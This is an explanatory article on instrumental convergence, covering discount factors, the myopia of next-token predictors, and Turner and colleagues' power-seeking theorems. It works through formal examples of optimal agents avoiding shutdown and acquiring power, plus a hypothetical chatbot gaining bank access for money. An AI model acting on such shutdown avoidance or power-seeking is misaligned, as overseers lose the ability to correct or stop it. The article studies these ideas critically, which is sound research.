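# Long-horizon reward maximization and instrumental convergence

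## What are return maximization, myopia and instrumental convergence?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful, above all staying in operation, keeping their goals intact and gaining resources. Philosophers and AI researchers have used it since the late 2000s to argue that a capable AI system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Most of the mathematical work on the thesis concerns the reward maximizers of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Large language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict text, and usually trained on rewards only afterwards. Whether the thesis fits one kind of system better than the other depends on what each training method gives credit for.

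### Rewards, returns and horizons

A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of an *agent*. At each step it is in some *state*, which includes its location, its remaining charge and which patches of floor are dirty. It picks an *action*, such as cleaning the next patch or driving to its dock. It then receives a *reward*, say 1 for cleaning a patch and 0 otherwise, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule, learned or designed, by which it picks an action in each situation. For example, part of the policy might be to go to the dock when the charge is below one fifth. If the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process*, which is the setting for most of the theory on this subject.

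What the agent maximizes is the *return*, the total reward it collects from now on. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, for every further step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0, only the first term remains. With γ below 1, the sum is finite even over an infinite future, provided the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ). This number is used as the agent's *effective horizon*, which is how far ahead rewards still matter noticeably.

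| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The horizon is only a rough scale, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 1 − 1/T, the interaction then lasts about T steps on average. Its length in real time depends on the length of a step. At ten steps a second, it lasts about two seconds for γ = 0.95 and only about ten seconds even for γ = 0.99.

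The horizon can change which choice is best. Suppose the vacuum has enough charge to clean three more patches. If it carries on, it collects three rewards and then stops for good. If it drives to the dock, it earns nothing for five steps and then cleans for twenty. Carrying on is worth 1 + γ + γ². Docking, counting only this one recharge, is worth γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁴. At γ = 0.5, carrying on is worth 1.75 and docking 0.06, so the best policy is to run the battery flat. At γ = 0.9 the values are 2.71 and 5.19, and at γ = 0.99 they are 2.97 and 17.3. The switch comes near γ = 0.84, an effective horizon of about six steps. Above that point, the best policy is to recharge, even though the reward is only for clean floor.

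Many tasks come in *episodes*, bounded runs after which no more reward is added to the return, such as a game of chess or one attempt at a mathematics problem. If the length is fixed and known, γ can be 1, because the sum has an end. Other tasks form a *stream*, which continues without resets. The undiscounted sum can then be infinite, so a common objective is *average reward*, the long-run reward per step. This is the value that (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₕ)/h approaches, in expectation, as the number of steps h grows without limit. A vacuum that repeatedly charges for five steps and cleans for twenty averages 0.8, while the one stuck under the sofa averages 0, however well it cleaned beforehand.

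That dead end under the sofa is a *terminal state*, a state the agent can never leave. Theorists use such states to model shutdown. Standard treatments of average reward often exclude them by assuming that early decisions have only temporary effects. This assumption is harmless for most engineering, but it rules out permanent shutdown, which by itself determines the agent's long-run average reward.

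### Prediction and myopia

A *next-token predictor* is a model whose developers train it only to give high probability to the next piece of text in a fixed body of data. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. At each position the model produces a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters so as to lower the *next-token loss*:

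L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A position adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

The tokens to the right of the bar come from the original text, not from the model's own guesses. Suppose a sentence in the data is "the cat sat on the mat and slept", and after the second "the" the model puts nearly all its probability on "sofa". The loss goes up, but the model still gets "mat" at the next position. The sentence existed before training began, so nothing the model outputs changes what comes next.

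Prediction can also be written as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the model's probabilities and the reward is the logarithm of the true token's probability. The vacuum's action affects both its reward and its next state, while the predictor's action affects only its reward. When actions don't influence later states, maximizing each reward separately also maximizes the sum, so γ = 0 and γ = 0.999 lead to the same best predictions if the model has enough capacity. Here, *myopia* means that the training objective does not reward an output for its effects on later inputs, later outputs or the world. Reinforcement learning researchers also call an agent with γ = 0 myopic, but in a slightly different sense, because the vacuum at γ = 0 ignores its actions' effect on its battery, whereas prediction from fixed data has no such effects to ignore.

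Predictors may still be able to plan. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties that people call myopia: not representing the future at all, placing no value on the accuracy of later predictions, and choosing outputs without regard to their consequences. It argues that ordinary language-model training has only the last, which it calls consequence-blindness. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply several moves on, so training favours looking ahead. Training also shapes a model's computations at one position to be useful at later positions. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". In informal experiments on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, blocking this kind of preparation did little harm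 to the smallest models and more harm to larger ones. The essay gives no figures for these experiments, and its author warns against relying on them.

Still, preparing to predict a later token is different from trying to change it. During training, a predictor gains nothing by choosing a word that would make the rest of the passage easier to predict, because the rest is already written. The essay concludes that consequence-blindness should rule out most instrumental convergence, since resources and survival are only useful for their consequences. But it adds some large qualifications. A consequence-blind model can still produce the words and plans of a power-seeking character if such a character fits the text. The assumption that the training data is fixed also becomes weaker once developers train on text that models wrote. Finally, a myopic training objective does not guarantee a myopic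 model, just as a reward function does not guarantee that a trained agent will have that reward as its goal.

### The thesis and its two halves

The modern argument for instrumental convergence begins with a short conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. In it, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Goal-seeking systems would tend to improve themselves, make their goals explicit as utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), protect those functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Even this first version of the argument allowed for exceptional systems that would want to alter their own utility functions.

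*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to the example of a chess program. If a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. The argument is as simple as Omohundro thinks it is, but it assumes that the goal covers future play. A system whose objective covered only the current move would lose nothing by being turned off afterwards.

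Most later writers quote the version of the thesis that Bostrom (2012) gave in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom proposed that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, for example, even though filing is useful for almost anything else they might want to do.

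Bostrom makes the premise about time explicit. His argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", because such an agent can often help bring the goal about if it is still around later. He also writes that even a superintelligent agent might leave some technology undeveloped, for reasons that include a discount rate so high that it discourages investment.

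But a second remark, in a footnote, shows that discounting restrains resource acquisition less than one might hope. Suppose an agent discounts the future exponentially and is considering whether to send out one more space probe a hundred million years from now. The resources the probe would bring back are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources needed to send it, so the comparison comes out much as it would for a probe launched now. A short horizon discourages using resources now for benefits that arrive much later, but it still allows a long series of acquisitions if each one soon returns more than it uses. The vacuum's recharging is a small case of the same thing, because the decision depends on the five-step wait, not on how many years it will go on cleaning.

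*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's formulation. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one of them. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

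This is a fair complaint about any argument that moves from "useful" to "pursued" without justification. It applies a little differently to a return maximizer, because anything that restrains such an agent must already be in its reward function, as a penalty. Given that function, an optimal agent pursues a means exactly when doing so gives the highest return. A useful means may still not be the best option. At γ = 0.5, recharging would bring the vacuum some reward later on, but the best policy skips it. Real systems also may not be well described as maximizing anything, which is a further gap between "useful" and "pursued" that Thorstad mentions and sets aside.

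*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the thesis in this setting. An action is instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it does so for a range of objectives. In Atari video games, for instance, not dying helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to see new things. The paper's theorems concern which actions are optimal for most reward functions, so they are relevant to Goal Pursuit only for agents that maximize return.

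Both halves of the thesis concern agents with goals about the future, which their present actions can help or hinder. Training on return rewards a model for influencing the future, over a horizon set by γ or the episode length, while next-token training on fixed data does not. Proposals such as David Silver and Richard Sutton's, for agents that learn from a continuing stream of experience, would make that horizon much longer. The choice of training objective may therefore determine how far instrumental convergence applies to a given system. Whether it does depends on how much the theorems rely on a long horizon and how closely trained systems resemble the optimal agents in them.

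## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and how much depends on a long horizon?

Turner and colleagues first circulated their theorems in 2019 as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. The final version, from 2021, dropped "farsighted" from the title, which was fair because they had by then proved one result for agents with any discount factor. But the results about shutdown, which people usually have in mind, still concern agents with the longest possible horizon. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the same model.

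### The model and its measure of power

The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. The theorems are about which actions are optimal under most reward functions when the environment stays fixed. In Pac-Man, for example, the maze, the ghosts and the controls stay the same, but any rating of the possible game screens can replace the usual score.

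Power in this work means the ability to achieve goals in general, and POWER, in capitals, is the formal measure of it:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and E is the average over such draws. V*(s, γ) is the highest expected return from state s under R, including the reward of s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent's choices can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If every later step brings a reward of 1, their discounted sum is γ/(1−γ), and POWER is 1.

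*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019) illustrates POWER with a small game. The agent first takes candy or waits. If it waits, it then chooses chocolate or a hug. Candy, chocolate and the hug are all permanent states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so the highest of n rewards averages n/(n+1). An agent with the candy has no choices left, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. An agent that has waited has two options, so the POWER of that state is 2/3. The POWER of the starting state depends on γ. Near γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent takes the better of candy and waiting, and POWER is about 2/3. Near γ = 1, the agent is in effect choosing among three permanent states, and POWER is about 3/4.

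The discount factor γ can also change which of two states has more POWER. Suppose the first state offers an immediate choice between two permanent states, so its POWER is 2/3. From the second, the agent must pass through an intermediate state before choosing among three permanent states. The second state's POWER is (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which exceeds 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. Likewise, if one roommate picks today's ice cream shop and the other decides where they will both live next year, γ determines which of them has more POWER.

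An action *seeks POWER* compared with another action if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The phrase describes where the action leads, not the agent's motive. None of the agents in the theorems values POWER for its own sake.

### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. The 2019 version used the probability that an action is optimal when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The 2021 version instead used a count over *orbits*. A reward function's orbit is the set of all variants produced by reassigning the same numbers to different states.

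Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show the idea on a stripped-down Pac-Man with three final outcomes. The player can die to a nearby ghost now, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If an agent rates the outcomes 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
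| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

Survival is best in four of the six ratings. This holds for any three different numbers, because swapping the ghost's number with a fruit's turns each rating that puts the ghost on top into one that favours survival.

In the 2021 paper, an action is optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many variants strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because equal counts are enough and variants that rate both actions equally are ignored. But the condition must hold in every orbit, including those generated from an unusual set of reward values.

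An orbit is defined for a probability distribution over reward functions, and a single reward function is a special case. If all states draw their rewards independently from one distribution, swapping rewards between states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. "Most" then means only that the action is at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative.

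### Keeping options open at any discount factor

Proposition 6.9 made the shorter title possible. Suppose that an agent can go left or right, and that going right lets it do everything that going left would, and perhaps more. Precisely, this means that states can be paired so that swapping each state with its partner turns every path open on the left into a path open on the right. With some further conditions that keep the two regions separate, going right then seeks POWER and is optimal for most reward functions, at every γ from 0 to 1.

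The proof uses the same swapping as the Pac-Man table. If left is strictly better under some reward function, exchanging the rewards of the paired states makes right strictly better, because a matching path on the right now gives the same rewards at the same times as the best left path did before the swap. Each reward function that makes left better therefore has its own counterpart that makes right better, so those that make left better cannot be the majority. The discount factor does not matter, because it reduces the rewards on both paths equally.

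On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone about to go shopping who can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say they hate the friend. After asking for a lift, they could still do everything they could have done after the insult, and they could also get the lift.

Turner also called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" in that interview. The paths have to match step for step. If the larger set of options is even one step further away than the smaller one, the rewards no longer arrive at the same times and the exact copy may not exist. Real environments seldom have parts that match this closely.

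The words "at every γ" can also mislead, because the proposition gives the direction of the tendency but not its strength. Suppose going left leads through one intermediate state to a single permanent state, while going right leads through one intermediate state to a choice of nine. With independent random rewards, right is optimal nine times in ten as γ approaches 1. Near γ = 0, the agent picks the better of the two intermediate states, so the split is close to even. An even split satisfies the definition of "most", so at γ = 0 the proposition is true but gives no information about power.

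In the 2019 version, Turner and colleagues proved two results for deterministic environments with independent, identically distributed rewards. There is no instrumental convergence when the discount factor γ is 0, and an environment has instrumental convergence exactly when the probability that some course of action is optimal changes with γ.

### Shutdown and average reward

The widely applicable results are about agents that maximize average reward, so only where an agent ends up matters, whether that is one final state or a loop of states repeated forever. Theorem 6.13 compares sets of these long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes, then ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. Because the length of the route doesn't affect average reward, the two sets don't have to match nearly as closely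 as Proposition 6.9 requires.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could remain forever. If the agent can also reach another such state, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. So if the first state represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

In Pac-Man, when a ghost is about to catch the player, dying leads immediately to one game-over screen. Staying alive can still lead to the game-over screen of any later level, or to circling the maze forever. Most ways of rating the screens therefore favour survival, although none of them is the game's own score.

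A textbook grid world in the 2019 version has eleven permanent states. If one of them represents shutdown, it has the highest reward under one in eleven reward functions, so avoiding it is optimal for the other ten in eleven. Turner and colleagues wrote that this fraction holds "no matter how complex the preventative action". That is correct in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, where even a very long detour does not reduce the agent's return, but this is also where the result depends most on a long horizon.

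The corollary applies to any single permanent state, including ones in which the agent is still running. Agents tend to avoid shutdown in the model because it is represented as one state among many. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same blank game-over screen. Turner agreed that average-reward maximizers would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, and suggested studying agents with a high discount factor instead.

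If all paths end in the same permanent state, they all have the same average reward, however long the agent survives first. An agent with a discount factor γ below 1 still benefits from postponing the end if it can collect better rewards beforehand than that state offers. The shutdown theorem therefore assumes an agent that could keep running forever, which no physical machine can. For a machine that will eventually stop, a long but finite horizon gives a stronger reason to avoid early shutdown than an infinite horizon does.

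### How far the horizon must reach

A small example shows what happens between the two extremes. An agent has two actions. One leads at the next step to shutdown, a permanent state where the agent keeps collecting a reward S. The other leads through d intermediate states, with rewards r₁ to r_d, to a choice among k permanent states. M is the highest reward among those k states. Each state's reward, including shutdown's, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

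From the next step on, shutdown has a return of S/(1−γ). The other route has a return of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈM/(1−γ)

Multiplying both by 1−γ turns the comparison into S against

X = (1−γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d) + γᵈM

The weights on the intermediate rewards add up to 1−γᵈ, and the weight on M is γᵈ. X is therefore a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1. Since S is uniform and independent of X, the chance that S is below any given value of X is just that value. The overall chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is the average of X. Each intermediate reward averages 1/2 and M averages k/(k+1), so

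P(avoiding shutdown is optimal) = (1−γᵈ)/2 + γᵈ · k/(k+1)

This is also the POWER that the starting state would have if shutdown were not an option. With k = 9, the formula simplifies to 0.5 + 0.4γᵈ:

| γ | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
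| 1 (limit) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The effect depends on how long the agent's effective horizon is compared with the delay before it reaches the options. An agent with a horizon of ten steps behaves almost like one with an infinite horizon when the options are one step away, but is practically indifferent to them when they are a hundred steps away. If the horizon equals the delay, roughly a third of the full effect remains.

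More options cannot make up for a short horizon. With d = 100 and γ = 0.99, raising k from nine to a million only increases the chance from 0.65 to 0.68, because the chance can never exceed (1 + γᵈ)/2.

If the nine permanent states are available immediately, d is 0 and the chance is 0.9 at every γ, including γ = 0. But the agent then only picks the best of ten rewards, and shutdown is rarely the best. It does nothing for the sake of a later benefit, so its choice involves no instrumental reasoning.

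A short horizon can reverse the tendency to avoid shutdown, not just weaken it as in the table. Suppose that high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x. The average reward is then 2/3. With k = 9 and d = 100, the chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is about 0.45 at γ = 0.9, 0.59 at γ = 0.99 and 0.85 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9, the long route averages many rewards, so it is nearly always worth about 2/3. Shutdown gives a single reward, which exceeds 2/3 with probability 5/9. Turner's essay contains a similar counterexample, in which most agents with skewed rewards go straight to a dead end.

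Corollary 6.14 cannot be extended to all discount factors, or even to all those close to 1. With d = 100 again, a counterexample is a reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1 to every other. Its orbit has one variant for each state that could get the 0. If the 0 is on shutdown, avoiding shutdown is better. If it is on one of the hundred intermediate states, shutdown is better at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because it gives 1 at each step while the other route misses one reward. For all other positions of the 0, the two actions are equally good. So shutdown is better under a hundred variants and worse under only one.

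When γ is very close to 1, the missed reward hardly affects the return, but the orbit count doesn't depend on the size of a difference. Under average reward the difference disappears, and the corollary holds. When rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such near-ties become rare as γ approaches 1, which is why the ten-in-eleven result could be stated for farsighted agents in general.

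Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment. Part of the difficulty is that the model has no natural way to represent resources. In a comment on Turner's essay, John Wentworth pointed out that these decision processes treat the whole world as a single state without parts, so it is hard even to express that two agents are competing for the same thing. Turner agreed. The theorems are about access to future states, and applying them to money, computing power or control over people is an interpretation.

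The underlying idea, however, does not require discounting or an infinite future. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the reinforcement learning theorems assume rather specific goals, namely discounted sums of rewards. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which an agent makes a limited number of choices and cares only about the final outcome. The agent's utility function is random, and no outcome is favoured in advance. Power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting under several definitions, although none of them can rank every pair of options.

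Such a tree might be only three moves deep, but its agent, like an average-reward maximizer, gives full weight to the outcome and none to the moves leading to it. The argument therefore requires a goal that extends as far into the future as the benefits of power, and in some environments those benefits arrive within a few moves.

### The strength of the tendency

For the toy environment in the 2021 paper, Corollary 6.14 implies that avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward for at least half of every orbit. The paper left open whether more symmetries would give a larger fraction, and Turner and Tadepalli showed that they do. The toy environment has four permanent states, one of which is shutdown. Any reward function that favours shutdown has three variants that do not, because shutdown can swap rewards with each of the other three states. At least three quarters of every orbit therefore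 favours avoiding shutdown.

For average reward, n alternatives to shutdown give a ratio of at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that only one reward function in a million may make immediate death optimal in Pac-Man. Their paper also shows that decision procedures can have such tendencies without being optimal.

An action that gains more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with rewards drawn from a uniform distribution and γ = 1. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The northern state gives access to three permanent options, and the north-eastern state gives access to two of the same three. For an agent whose best option is one of the shared two, going north is only a detour.

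An action can increase an agent's power without being optimal for most goals. On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. They could spend a moment upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too, but for most destinations it is better to leave at once. The theorems can link POWER to optimality only where their symmetry conditions hold.

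### The authors' caveats

Turner and colleagues state in the 2021 paper that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Many real tasks are only partially observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They also acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

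An appendix notes that POWER oddly credits you with the power to win the lottery, because some policy would have you pick the winning ticket. The appendix therefore sketches a version that counts only policies the agent could find. Under this version, an agent can gain power just by learning more about its environment.

Turner's essay adds that the theorems do not show that seeking POWER is bad for other agents or hard to discourage. On AXRP, Turner said that the paper alone should not significantly change beliefs about real-world AI risk. In May 2023, Turner went further in a note at the top of both that essay and *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post about the stronger bounds. Turner called the work correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner argued that reward functions are not goals, that real policies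 are not optimal, and that reward usually determines how the network's parameters change during training.

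## Do the theorems apply to a next-token predictor?

Turner's second thoughts were about agents trained on rewards. A model that has only learned to predict text is further from the theorems than that, because most of their conditions fail before anyone has to ask whether a reward is a goal. How a predictor fares against the conditions that Turner and colleagues set depends on whether it is in training or writing text of its own:

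| The theorems need | In training on fixed text | When writing its own text |
|---|---|---|
| States the agent can see | The text so far | The text so far, but not its readers or their world |
| Actions that affect the next state | No, the next token comes from the data | Yes, the chosen token joins the text |
| A reward for each state | No, the score depends on the probabilities given | No reward at all |
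| An optimal policy | Roughly, as a predictor | Nothing to be optimal for |
| Actions that leave more open than others | No | Only by not ending the text |

### What could be swapped in training

The biggest obstacle to applying the theorems to training is that the model's actions don't affect which text comes next. Suppose we replace the usual score with an arbitrary reward for each stretch of text, as in the theorems. Every policy then passes through the same stretches and collects the same rewards, so every policy is optimal for every reward function and all actions lead to equal POWER. No variant in any orbit strictly favours one action over another. The theorems' "most" requires only that at least as many variants favour one action as the other, which is trivially true here because both counts are zero.

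The training data can still be swapped. If someone exchanged "cat" and "dog" throughout the text, the same training procedure would produce a model that predicts "dog" where the original model predicted "cat". The procedure is therefore *retargetable*, meaning that its result changes when its goal input changes. But the change is in the model's immediate output, not in some later state of affairs.

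Turner and Tadepalli show why this matters with the opening screen of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five actions. Suppose the player will die unless they start by climbing down a ladder. If a procedure picks the opening action with the highest reward, each action has the highest reward in a fifth of the variants, so in four-fifths of them the player does something else and dies. If the procedure instead goes by the reward of the screen visible at step 1,000, the player has to be alive to reach the highest-reward screen in most variants, so in most of them the player climbs down and survives.

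They therefore list retargetability over actions among the cases where their results should not worry us, calling it "less concerning, but also less practically useful". The claim about usefulness has not held up, since large language models are first trained to predict the next token. The claim that it is less concerning seems right to me mathematically, because the fact that a procedure can be directed at any next word does not imply that it will tend to keep its options open.

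### Counting continuations

Once the model writes its own text, each token it picks changes the state, so generation is a decision process. The model receives no reward at this stage, but we can still ask what most reward functions over texts would favour.

If all texts have the same length, say 100 tokens, then every first token has the same number of possible continuations. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, that number is 50,257⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁶⁵. Swapping "The" and "Help" at the start of every text, with the rest unchanged, turns any reward function that favours starting with "The" into one that favours "Help" by the same margin, and vice versa. This works at every γ, because the rewards still arrive at the same steps. In Proposition 6.9, the options on the right contained a copy of those on the left. Here each side contains a copy of the other, so the result is an exact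 tie. By this count, the first words of a plan to take over a data centre keep no more options open than any other first words of the same length.

The exception is the end-of-text token, which stops the writing and is the closest equivalent to shutdown. Suppose the model can choose between two ordinary tokens, a and b, and an end token, and makes at most three choices. Fifteen texts are possible. One is empty, seven start with a, and seven start with b. If we rate the finished texts at random, stopping immediately is best one time in fifteen, much as in the shutdown theorem.

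Continuing to write only keeps open the choice of which text to finish, and prediction training doesn't reward keeping that choice open. If a tenth of the training texts end at a certain point, the loss is lowest when the model gives the end token a probability of 0.1 there, so a good predictor ends its texts about as often as the people who wrote the data did. Lowering that probability to 0.01 to write for longer would raise the average loss at that point from 0.33 to 0.47.

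### Goals about texts and goals about the world

The tie between first tokens is a case of a more general result about what goals are allowed to depend on. Imagine a machine with a screen and two buttons, and an agent that presses one button and then makes ten more presses. If the first press is left, the screen goes blank permanently, though the agent can keep pressing. If the first press is right, each later press shows a picture, a cat for left and a dog for right.

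| What the goal is about | Outcomes with the screen blank | Outcomes with the screen on | Chance that keeping it on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last picture | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole series of pictures | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The whole series of presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

The chances assume that every outcome gets an independent random rating. Convergence is moderate for goals about the final state and extremely strong for goals about everything the agent observes. It vanishes for goals that may also depend on the agent's own actions, because each series of button presses is then a separate outcome, even if nothing appears on the screen. An agent with a random goal of this kind would appear to press buttons at random. Goals about texts are also of this kind, because the tokens are both the actions and the outcome.

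This is little reason to feel safer. If most goals in an environment favour staying switched on, we can reverse that just by adding a log file that records every action. Each series of actions then ends in a different state, so the count includes a vast number of goals about log entries, which nobody has given or would want to give a machine. If we count only goals about the rest of the world, most of them still favour staying on.

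The same goes for a chatbot, whose messages people read and act on. Suppose its goal is to receive as much money as possible from its customers. A message that gets it access to a customer's bank account leaves it better placed to do that than a greeting does, although equally many strings can follow either. The symmetry of texts would therefore not restrain a system that wrote in order to change the world. A predictor differs from such a system because its training never scored an output by what happened afterwards, and the argument depends almost entirely on that difference.

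### Looking ahead inside the model

Myopia can be a property of the training objective, of the computation inside the model, or of the character whose words the model is writing. Next-token training on fixed data guarantees only that the objective is myopic. It still rewards a model for preparing to predict later tokens, but not for influencing what those tokens are. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, allow this preparation because the computation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions.

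Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much language models prepare for later tokens. They distinguish *pre-caching*, in which a model computes something it doesn't need now because it may help later, from *breadcrumbs*, in which the computation that helps now also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained some models normally and others "myopically", removing the training signal from later losses to earlier positions. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

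They first used an artificial task in which a random number x appears at each position. The right answer is usually x itself, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, so it helps to compute each one in advance. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a scaled loss of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. When the sum was required only 1% of the time, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines in advance even in this version, where about nine in ten of them are never needed.

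On English text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions at all got 5.33. Most of the benefit of context therefore came from breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family of models, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, which is still tiny by current standards. The Pythia measurement is rougher because Wu and colleagues started from models that had already had ordinary training, but it agrees with the informal experiments described earlier.

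*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more vivid example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers approximated part of its network with 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before that second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

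"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half the Claude 3.5 Haiku poems it examined, either because the tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained on more than next-token prediction, so its rhymes can't show what prediction alone produces.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it included base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at a single position near the end of a couplet's first line. In most models this changed the rhyme of the second line, and often the words leading up to it. The researchers also removed the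 last word from second lines the models had written, and had the models fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead such planning reaches. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. The largest Qwen-3 model they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, meets this standard over short distances. For example, it writes "an" partly because features for "accountant" are already active. When they altered the rhyme features in couplets, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary rhyming, but the words before it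 suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

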